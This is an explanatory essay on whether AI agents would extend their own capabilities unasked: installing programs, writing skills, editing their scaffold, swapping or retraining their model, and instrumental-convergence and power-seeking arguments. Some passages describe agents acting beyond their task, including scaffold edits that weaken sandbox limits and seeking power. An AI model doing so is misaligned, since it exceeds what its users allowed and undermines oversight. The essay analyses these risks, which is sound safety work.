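# Whether AI systems would acquire new software on their own to extend their capabilities

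## The parts of an AI agent and how each can be extended

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and continue until a task is done. Many agents act by running commands on a computer, which also lets them install software, store new programs and, with enough access, load a different AI model. An agent can therefore gain abilities during a task. Discussions of AI safety often conflate whether agents can extend themselves in this way, and how well, with whether they would do it unasked. Both questions matter to anyone who relies on tests of an agent, because an agent that passed a test may behave differently once it has new software.

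Extending an AI system's capabilities can mean anything from calling a calculator to retraining a neural network. Whether a system would do this on its own depends on the kind of extension.

### What an agent consists of

The core of an AI agent is its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a network of simple processing units, with a number for the strength of each connection. These numbers are the weights. Training adjusts them over a very large set of examples, and once training stops they determine how the model responds to the text it receives. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that a computer can load and run. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model by training it further on chosen data. Some developers let anyone download their weights (an "open-weight" release), while others keep them on their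 own servers and let customers send text to the model and get text back.

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it that turns this text into actions is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold's four components are the standing instructions, the memory, the tools, and the control logic that determines what runs when.

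A tool is any program or service the agent can call. The most important is usually the shell, or command line, which runs whatever command it receives. An agent's memory is mostly files. Each Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent saves notes as it goes, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of the next session. Skills combine features of tools and memory. A skill is a stored package of instructions, often with code. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes an open format in which each skill is a folder. The agent sees only each skill's name and a short description at startup, and reads the full instructions when a task matches.

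An agent also gets permissions and computing power from outside. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, for instance by blocking the internet or making most folders read-only. It may not cover every tool the agent uses. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

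### One cycle of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to analyze what the speakers say in a folder of 500 audio recordings, but the computer has no speech recognition program.

The scaffold first assembles a long text containing the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here the model replies with a request to run a command that lists the folder's contents. The scaffold checks that the permissions allow the command, runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The text now includes the 500 file names. The model's next request is for a command that checks whether the machine has a transcription program, and the output is "command not found". The cycle repeats until the model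 replies without requesting a tool.

The model retains nothing between these requests. All its information about the folder is in the text that the scaffold resends each time. That text has a maximum length, called the context window, and when it gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish a task's temporary state, which normally disappears when the task ends, from the agent's configuration, which carries over to the next task. Much of what looks like an agent learning on the job is part of this temporary state.

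### Six kinds of extension

The agent with 500 recordings and no way to listen to them has several options, which reach further and further into its own workings.

| Kind of extension | What changes | How long it lasts | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use a tool it was given | Only the text of the current task | Until the task ends | Permission to call the tool |
| 2. Install an existing program | The software on the machine | Until someone removes it or resets the machine | A command line and a download source |
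| 3. Write a tool and keep it | A new file, often a skill | As long as the file survives and the agent can find it | A folder that outlasts the session |
| 4. Edit its own scaffold | Instructions, memory rules, tool interfaces or control logic | Every later session, until someone reverts it | Write access to the scaffold, and a reload |
| 5. Replace or retrain the model that drives it | The weights behind every decision | Until the next replacement | Weights, hardware and a way to put the model into service |
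| 6. Improve the procedure for making changes | How the agent finds, tests and keeps changes | Through every later change that uses the procedure | Write access to the procedure, plus the access each change needs |

**Using a tool it was given.** If whoever set up the agent had connected a transcription service, the agent would call it 500 times and then continue with the analysis. The agent would start its next session unchanged.

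**Installing a program.** Without such a service, an agent's obvious option is to download a program from a registry, a public store of software packages, skills or models. OpenAI's *Whisper* is a free speech recognition program that takes one command to install, a second to install ffmpeg, a common audio utility, and a third to transcribe the files. Real Python's *Whisper* identifies the registry as PyPI, where Python programmers get most of their packages. The agent needs some judgement to choose among Whisper's six model sizes. They need between about 1 and 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the smallest runs roughly ten times as fast as the largest but generally makes more mistakes.

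Whisper is a neural network, so the agent in this example downloads a set of weights. Those weights only turn sound into text. The agent's own model still chooses every command, so downloading Whisper counts as installing a tool.

**Writing a tool and keeping it.** An agent could sensibly write a script that splits long recordings, runs Whisper on the pieces, retries the failures and dates each transcript. If it saves the script as a skill, it can reuse it on the next folder of audio. Writing a speech recogniser from scratch would be a poor use of time, because the hard part is the training. In *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) describes his own experience of working this way with Pi, the small coding agent underneath the popular assistant OpenClaw. Pi's design favours asking the agent to extend itself over downloading somebody else's extension. The agent writes the code, reloads, tests it and repeats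 until it works. Ronacher specified the extensions he describes but wrote none of them, and he throws skills away when he no longer needs them.

**Editing the scaffold.** Five hundred transcripts will probably overflow the context window, and the automatic summary may lose details the analysis needs. An agent with write access to its scaffold could change the summarising rule to save full transcripts to disk and keep only the findings in context. It could also add a check that prevents the task from ending until 500 transcripts exist. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the editable scaffold into four parts. These two edits fall under context management and verification, respectively. The other two parts are control (when to plan, when to break out of a repeating loop) and the interface that turns the model's requests into actions.

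The boundary between writing tools and changing the scaffold is blurry. Ren and colleagues define the scaffold to include tools, so even the saved transcription script counts as a scaffold change. But they separate skills that act on the task from skills that act on the agent's own configuration, which is close to the distinction in the table. The distinction is useful in practice because an agent needs much less access to add a file to a skills folder than to rewrite its control loop.

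How much of a scaffold can be changed depends on its design. An August 2026 essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a range of designs. Conservative scaffolds have a fixed core that skills and plugins can extend. Pi has four built-in tools, and everything else is an extension that the agent can write and reload. In DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the models, the sandboxes and the control loop are all swappable plugins. When the sandbox is a plugin, an edit to the scaffold can also weaken the limits on the agent, a risk the essay mentions.

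**Replacing or retraining the model.** The easier option is to switch to another model that somebody else already runs. In Claude Code, a user can switch between Anthropic's models with a short command, and an agent able to change the equivalent setting might move the recordings job to a stronger model. It is harder to download an open-weight checkpoint, perhaps fine-tune it on corrected transcripts full of the speakers' jargon, run it, and connect the scaffold to it. The instructions, memory and tools could all stay the same, with a different set of weights generating the commands. Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slower and more expensive than changes to the scaffold, with effects across everything the agent does. Scaffold changes are also easier to undo.

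**Improving the procedure for making changes.** Suppose the agent tried two other programs before Whisper and found out only after 300 files that both garbled strong accents. It could rewrite its standing instructions for adopting software so that it tests each candidate on ten recordings a person has already transcribed and compares the errors before committing to one. The new instructions should help the next time the agent needs a program, even if the job is reading scanned letters, though they don't improve the transcripts it already has. Shah and Kathrotia treat whether a system can edit its own improvement procedure as a design choice. Restricting edits to the scaffold that does the task keeps the search for improvements predictable, while letting the system edit its own optimizer can produce better search tools but takes more computing. Whether such gains compound is a separate empirical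 question.

None of these six extensions necessarily improves the agent. An agent can install a worse program or break its own memory, and this would show only in its performance on later tasks.

### Why installing software is easy and changing the model is hard

Coding agents can install and write software because their normal work requires it. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test expects it to run the test, which often requires first installing the project's dependencies. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could, including package managers and scripts. An agent with a command line and internet access generally needs no further access to install existing programs, and it may not even need the internet to write its own. Permissions restrict what it can do. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto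 mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. A sandbox without a network connection prevents downloads altogether.

Changing the model is harder, first because the agent may not have access to the weights. If the model is closed-weight, the agent runs commands on the user's machine but the weights are on the developer's servers, so its command line gives it no more access to them than any paying customer has. The agent could still fine-tune an open-weight model and switch to that, but the result might well be a weaker agent.

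The hardware an agent needs depends on the models it runs. Whisper's largest version fits in 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, but a model good enough to drive a capable agent usually needs far more. Training takes still more computing power, though how much depends on whether one starts from scratch or from an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and says initial training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It rates the later stage of training, which includes fine-tuning, as only moderately demanding in computing power.

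Putting the new model into service may be the easiest step. A service has to answer the scaffold's requests in the format it expects, and a person or the agent has to change the address where the scaffold sends them. Bolin notes that Codex works with any service that follows the right interface, and that the address is a configurable setting. The overall difficulty therefore depends heavily on where the agent runs. An agent on a laptop can't get either the weights or the hardware it would need. An agent working inside an AI company, on the systems that train and serve models, could have everything it needs nearby, so permissions would be the main barrier.

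### Capability and propensity

Access and skill together determine what an agent can do, but not what it will do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For self-extension, the relevant propensity is how often an agent, without being told to, does something it is able to do.

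The two behave differently when one tries to measure them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing, where the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability (not the weights, as above), b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

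P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely when θ is inside the range and becomes less likely as θ moves below or above it. If b₂ goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Readiness to install software seems to fit this pattern. An agent with too little of it reports that it cannot process audio and gives up on the 500 recordings, while one with too much installs packages when a supplied tool would have done the job. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make their test questions deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer reflects a tendency more than a lack of ability. Tests of agents need the same caution, because an agent that never installs anything may be disinclined to, or may not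 know how.

The wording of the request matters just as much. If the user writes "install Whisper and transcribe these", a successful run is evidence of capability but almost no evidence of propensity. The same is true of Ronacher's extensions, since he asked for every one. If the user asks only for an analysis of the recordings, the agent has to come up with the idea of installing a speech recogniser, but the task plainly calls for one and most users would be glad of it. People worry about an agent that is asked to summarise some text files and installs a speech recogniser anyway because it might be useful.

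## The difference between using a tool and improving oneself

The agent with 500 recordings gained an ability when it installed Whisper, but its model and its instructions stayed the same. Most people would hesitate to call that self-improvement. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and then does better at every later task is a clearer case. Researchers disagree about which of the many changes in between count as self-improvement and how much the agent itself has to contribute.

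### Definitions in use

Ren and colleagues, who treat an agent as a model plus a scaffold, define self-improvement as a lasting update to either one that the agent itself brings about. They split each update into two steps. The agent first works on some tasks, which produces a learning signal such as a record of its actions, a critique or a proposed edit. An update rule then turns the signal into a durable change. In simplified notation,

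new agent = U(agent so far, E(agent, tasks)),

where E is the run that produces the signal and U is the rule that applies it. The agent doesn't have to carry out U. If an outside training program adjusts the weights using the agent's own records, the result still counts, because the agent's behaviour determined the data. Working notes that disappear with the task don't count, however useful they were.

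Nothing in this formula requires the agent to get better. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, add that requirement. Their survey covers agents that write software, and they apply four criteria:

- The change affects an identifiable part of the agent, such as its memory, its control logic or its weights.
- The system generates the change from its own coding experience.
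- The agent keeps the change and actually uses it in later work. Storing it is not enough.
- The agent then does better than its earlier version under comparable conditions.

The criterion about parts excludes some well-known systems. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has a model criticise and revise its own draft. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms by generating and testing candidate programs. Both improve the output without changing the system that produces it, so Zhou and colleagues class them as ordinary task solving.

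Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use a broader definition in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They say a system improves itself if it helps to produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs, so Self-Refine qualifies. Their main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, where a fixed outside evaluator determines what counts as better, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind. Chen and colleagues also point out that AlphaEvolve's discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development, which makes it awkward to exclude from self-improvement. A faster algorithm it discovers is more than a task output once somebody uses it to train the next model.

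The machinery of improvement is the main subject of Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They use the term "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and they write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ),

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback that guides the change, and I is the improver. X can be an output, the model, the scaffold or even the environment in which the agent practises. The feedback can come from people, from test results, from other AI models, or from a mechanism that itself changes with experience. The process is recursive when I is among the things that change and the next round runs on the revised version. An agent can get better round after round under a fixed improver without any recursion.

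Some people use "recursive" more loosely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Its lowest level is self-modification, which may not improve performance at all. A polymorphic virus, for example, rewrites its own code without performing any better. The next level, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself. Liu and colleagues would not call the weak kind recursive, so two papers can describe the same behavior in a system and still differ on whether it counts as recursive self-improvement.

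### Five tests

These definitions, together with one question that they mostly leave aside, yield five tests that can be applied to any particular change.

1. Persistence: once the task is over and its temporary state is gone, does the agent still have the change without anyone making it again?
2. Transfer: on new tasks that played no part in making or choosing the change, does the agent do better with it than without it, on the same budget?
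3. Authorship: did the agent's own activity bring about the change, or did a person or another system?
4. Location: if someone copied the agent's weights and scaffold files to an empty computer with no network connection, would the gain come along?
5. Recursion: given the same starting system and the same budget, does the changed agent produce a bigger next improvement than the unchanged agent would?

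Persistence is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues rank changes by how long they last. A revised answer is gone when the episode ends, weights adapted during use last for a session, and scaffold changes can accumulate indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues count reuse within a single long task as enough. Live-SWE-agent, one of their examples, writes small utilities for itself while it repairs software. If it loses them when the repair is finished, it meets their reuse criterion but fails the persistence test as stated here.

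For transfer, Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the expected gain:

ΔJ = E[s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B)].

A is the agent before the change, A′ is the agent after it, q is a task from the range where the change is supposed to help, B is the budget given to both versions, and s is the score. Both versions get the same budget because a changed agent often also gets extra attempts or computing time, which can raise the score by themselves. A change can easily persist without transferring. Zhou and colleagues describe CTIM-Rover, which added memories of past tasks to an existing coding agent and did no better than the original. Its developers think the memories probably distracted it.

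Authorship comes in degrees, since an agent may have the idea for a change, make it, check it or put it into use while people do the rest. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who or what checks the changes. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may check them while people audit the outcomes, or the system may approve its own changes without human review. Most of the literature is in the second group. An agent can also author a change without initiating it, as when it installs a program on request.

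The surveys are little help in deciding whether a tool is inside or outside the agent, because Ren and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all list tools among the agent's parts. Taken literally, this would make any large model that an agent can call part of that agent. The copying test is cruder but more useful for working out what the agent could still do after losing its connections.

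Recursive improvement is the hardest kind to establish. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Rising scores don't establish this, because a fixed improver can also produce a series of better agents. The right test is to give an old and a new improver the same system to work on and the same resources. In one such comparison that Liu and colleagues report, a second round of improvement added 7.2 points with an updated improver and 4.9 without the update. Another compared a research agent produced by an automated search with the improver that had produced it. After three runs each, the agent reached about 0.780 and the improver about 0.782, which is no evidence that either is better.

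Few studies run this experiment. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 claims of a better improver and found a matched comparison of improvers in 14. Only 4 of the 26 compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same start. These counts are somewhat uncertain, because independent coders agreed only 83% of the time on whether a study had a matched comparison. Most systems may have no later improver to compare, since the improver is almost always a fixed program, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026).

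A system can also change its improvement procedure without making it better. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent that can do this by rewriting the text that guides its proposals for changes. The paper grades such systems from L0, where the system makes no lasting changes on its own, to L5, where an independent evaluator has verified a recursive gain. Being able to edit that text is not enough for a system to reach L5.

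### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to six things an agent might do. Several answers depend on details, which the rest of this subsection discusses.

| What the agent does | Persistence | Transfer | Authorship | Location | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a calculator it was given | No | No lasting change to test | Only the call | Borrowed | No |
| Installs a library | Yes, until a reset | Yes, on tasks that need it | The installation, not the code | Borrowed | Rarely |
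| Writes and saves a skill | Yes | Often, but needs testing | Yes | In the agent | Only if the skill helps it make changes |
| Calls a stronger model | No | No lasting change to test | Only the call | Borrowed | Not by itself |
| Downloads a fine-tuned variant and runs on it | Yes | If the variant is better | The swap, not the training | In the agent after the swap | Possibly |
| Trains a successor and runs on it | Yes | If the successor is better | Yes, if it chose the data and ran the training | In the successor | If the successor is better at training models |

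An agent that multiplies two numbers with a calculator is clearly using a tool without improving itself. It gets a correct product, but it could already call the calculator, so it starts its next session with the same abilities, however many calculations it has done.

An installed library changes what the agent can do next week, but somebody else wrote all of it. The copying test is least stable here because the result depends on what is copied. A copy of the whole disk would include Whisper, but a copy of the agent's own files would not, and without a network the agent couldn't download it again. Ren and colleagues also allow for skills that work like an installer, which the agent applies once to make a lasting change. If an agent saved its instructions for installing Whisper, it would have those instructions on the empty computer, but not Whisper itself. Ren and colleagues class such skills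 with those that act on the agent itself, so by their definition installing software can be closer to self-modification than everyday usage suggests.

The script from the recordings example, which splits the audio and retries failures, does well on four of the tests if it also works on the next folder, though it still needs Whisper. It doesn't contribute to recursion, because better transcripts don't help the agent write better scripts. A skill for testing new tools before adopting them might do so. Ren and colleagues consider the loop closed once an agent uses such a skill to improve its skills, including the testing skill itself.

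A single call to a stronger model looks like the calculator in the table, which seems odd given how much more the model can do. Small additions change the classification. If the agent adds a standing instruction to consult the stronger model on hard problems, the instruction persists and probably transfers, but the gain still depends on the stronger model. If the agent instead asks the stronger model to rewrite its scaffold, the new scaffold survives copying to the empty computer, even if the agent never calls the stronger model again. But it is doubtful whether the agent counts as the author of that change, since it only asked for the work.

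The difference between where an improvement is located and who made it is clearest when an agent replaces its weights with better ones it has downloaded. The new weights are then part of the agent and would be included in a copy of it, but other people trained them, and the old weights did not improve. One could say either that the system improved itself by replacing a part or that the old agent found its own replacement, depending on what one takes the agent to be.

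Training a successor involves more of the agent's own work, but it is easy to count too much of it as self-improvement. Liu and colleagues note that in benchmarks where agents train models, the trained model may not be the one that drives the agent. An agent that fine-tunes a small model to sort email has built a product, and the agent itself changes only if the new model takes over its decisions. Even then, a successor that scores higher on ordinary tasks may be no better at making the next one. Liu and colleagues cite results from HGM, a system for evolving coding agents, which showed that an agent's current score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform.

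### Where the agent ends

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that parts of a mind can lie outside the skull. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so the rotation on the screen replaces one they would otherwise have to imagine. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

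Their other example is about memory. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, gets there by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. They list four features that make the case convincing: Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, he can get the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

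The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first concerns processing, and implies that a calculator someone always carries may be part of that person's cognitive system. The second, which is more contentious, is that beliefs can lie outside the brain. Only the first matters for tools, so applying it to an AI agent does not require deciding whether the agent has beliefs.

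The notes that Claude Code loads at the start of each session are much like Otto's notebook. A library that an agent installs for one job and never opens again is more like a guidebook consulted once. Clark and Chalmers say we would have much less reason to credit Otto with a standing belief in that case. The stronger model is harder to classify. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why another person couldn't be part of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and access. By that standard, an agent that sent every difficult question to the same outside model and acted on the answers would seem to include that model.

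Whether a resource is part of an agent would then depend on how reliably the agent can reach it. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real mental resources are the ones a person can take anywhere, and they grant it some merit. They reply that the brain also loses capacities temporarily, in sleep or intoxication, and that a resource need only be generally available when needed. The objection seems stronger for software agents, because an operator can deliberately cut off an outside model within seconds, perhaps because the agent is misbehaving. The extended mind argument is mostly about what an agent can do in normal operation, which differs from what it can do after someone disconnects it from the model.

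What counts as the core of an AI system is also uncertain. A person has one brain, but one set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once and produce different characters in them. The "self" that improves could be a single running conversation (an instance), the weights, the persona (the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant) or the whole system of model and scaffold. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes recent work on which of these to treat as the self. Beckmann and Butlin compare views that identify the self with an instance, or with a persona tied either to an instance or to a model. Douglas and colleagues found that the identity boundary a system is given can influence how it behaves and describes itself. Anthropic has proposed the Assistant persona, rather than the underlying model, as the object of moral consideration.

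Whether switching to the downloaded variant counts as self-improvement depends on what the agent is. If the agent is its weights, the swap replaces it with a different agent, so no agent has improved. If the agent is a persona, the swap is an improvement as long as the new weights produce the same character with more ability. If the agent is the whole system, the swap is an ordinary change of parts. If the agent is a single instance, even a temporary tool might count as a lasting gain, because the instance itself is temporary.

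*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* adds that two systems can realise the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern, so copying an agent may create a second subject. The whole system is usually the most practical unit when asking what an AI system will do in the world, since the model can't act without the scaffold. It is a less obvious choice when asking what the system might want to preserve.

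### Whether the distinction matters for risk

If an agent breaks into a server with a program it downloaded, the server's owner has no reason to care whether the skill came from the program or from the model's weights. From this point of view, the difference between using a tool and improving oneself is mostly a matter of classification, and evaluations should measure what the agent can do with everything it can obtain.

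Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offered a way to compare such gains. They looked at tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data, and they expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have achieved the same result. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores p on some benchmark, and adding a tool raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is then

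CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute.

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on these benchmarks by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. The improvement depends on both the model's weights, which hold the learned habit of calling the calculator at the right moment, and the calculator, which does the arithmetic.

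Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Some techniques reduced the training needed but used more computing each time the model ran. LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions, achieved a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark but used roughly 80 times as much computing per problem.

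The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and where they had no suitable larger model for comparison, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one case, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 percentage points higher, and a better way of checking solutions added 8 points, so they estimated that the better checking was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same method gave a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning plus majority voting on a set of hard mathematics problems. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

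The measure also fails for agents that install software. A language model that only produces text can't run a program, however much compute went into its training, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing one agent design with another. They conclude that developers should test for dangerous capabilities with the best available enhancements, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do later. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

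A one-time 20-fold gain is a different kind of risk from a gain that leads to further gains. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic and nothing else. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, may be one-time gains with little room for improvement. They estimate that a small model gained about a factor of 10 from training on the answers of larger ones, but the largest models can't gain anything this way because there is no better model to train on.

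One technique in their review does build on its own results. A model writes programming puzzles and solves them, a computer checks the solutions, and the model trains on the correct ones. The improved model then writes the next set of puzzles. The gain was above 22 relative to a model with no fine-tuning for code. Even this loop is recursive only in the weak sense, because the model gets better at its part while the procedure of writing, checking and training stays as the researchers designed it. If only changes to the improver can make each round more productive than the last, then calculators and transcription programs are irrelevant to any runaway process, and someone worried about one has a much smaller set of changes to watch.

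This seems right about forecasting, but it doesn't make borrowed capability safe, because one large gain at the wrong moment may be enough to cause serious harm. Borrowing can also lead to recursive improvement. An agent that installs a fine-tuning library written by others may use it to train a better successor. One advantage of borrowed tools is that whoever is in charge can sometimes take them away. Revoking access to a stronger model removes its future help, but doesn't undo any changes it has already made to the agent's scaffold.

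## The argument that a capable agent would seek more capability

An agent that can install programs and rewrite its own instructions might never do so unless asked. The classic argument that it would do so on its own predates today's agents. According to this argument, ability is useful for almost any purpose, so almost any capable system with a purpose will try to get more of it.

### From chess to a general claim

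The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on that paper, uses a chess robot as an example. A good move helps the robot in one game, but a better search algorithm helps it in every later game, so changes to its own software are among the most valuable actions it could take. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot spends resources on such an improvement once and benefits for as long as it runs. His shortest version, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that a system whose goal is good chess should improve its algorithms if that would make it play better.

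The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more general. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. One such goal is cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning improves decisions of every kind. Another is better technology, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into results, such as algorithms that let a software agent think faster on the same hardware. The agent with 500 recordings gets better technology when it installs Whisper, while moving to a stronger model would be cognitive enhancement.

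Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. "Goal" and "want" need similar care, because in this literature they can simply describe how a system acts, regardless of what happens inside it.

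Neither author lists his premises in quite this way, but the argument seems to need five:

1. The agent pursues goals over time.
2. More capability would help with most of the goals it might have.
3. The agent recognises this.
4. The expected gain is larger than the cost and the risk.
5. Nothing the agent learned in training outweighs the gain.

If all five hold, the agent will try to become more capable even though nobody has asked it to. Popular versions of the argument are shorter. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost anything one might want. This version omits the steps between usefulness and behaviour, which most of the objections concern.

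### Goals and foresight

Today's agents mostly get their goals from their users, and those goals may last only as long as the task. The chess robot has a reason to invest in a better algorithm because its goal of winning will still apply next year. An agent whose only goal is to analyze 500 recordings has no such reason to prepare for recordings it might be given next month.

Omohundro argues that capable systems will come to have stable, consistent goals. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each leg and ending up no better off by its own standards. Competitors can exploit preferences like these, and a system able to inspect itself would want to remove them before anyone exploited them. In the limit, it would act as if it were maximising expected utility (the average value of the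 outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Bostrom is less sure that the pressure is so strong. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little from some incoherence, and might save effort by leaving it alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected utility maximisation in his proofs but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce it.

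The argument for self-extension can still hold if an agent isn't perfectly coherent. Its goal only has to last long enough to make acquiring new software worth the effort, and some jobs take days. Tarsney also expects developers to build more agentic systems, because software that carries out long plans on its own can replace human labour. An agent with a standing instruction to keep a website running has a goal much more like the chess robot's.

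The agent also has to notice that more capability would help. Bostrom thinks this becomes more likely as intelligence rises, which is why he concentrates on hypothetical superintelligent agents. Current models can discuss the idea because they were trained on a great deal of human writing about it, but that is weak evidence that an agent will think of it halfway through a job, when its context is all about audio files.

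### What the theorems about power prove

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, a speech recogniser promotes the goal of analysing recordings but not the goal of proofreading an essay. The convergence thesis requires something that helps with most goals, and researchers have tried to prove that power does. Power here means roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and capability is one source of it.

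Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, their agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, with every further step into the future discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V\*(s) is the total discounted reward from s if the agent acts optimally, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent in a high-power state could do well under many reward functions.

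"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures from another, the first state has more power than the second under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other way round. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room and settle in one of three places. If the four endings have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Switching off gets the highest reward in only 6, so an agent that wants the highest reward enters the room in the other 18. By the same reasoning, we might expect an agent to install software, because more programs let it reach more endings.

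Thorstad thinks this kind of counting proves little about real agents. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the simple case, with nine harmless endings instead of one, the highest reward is in Dreamland three times out of four, so most agents would go there. The original result depends on the number of states predicting what the agent does, so it can't be defended by replying that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Counting software packages raises the same problem, since 1,000 nearly identical packages in a registry don't give an agent 1,000 reasons to install one.

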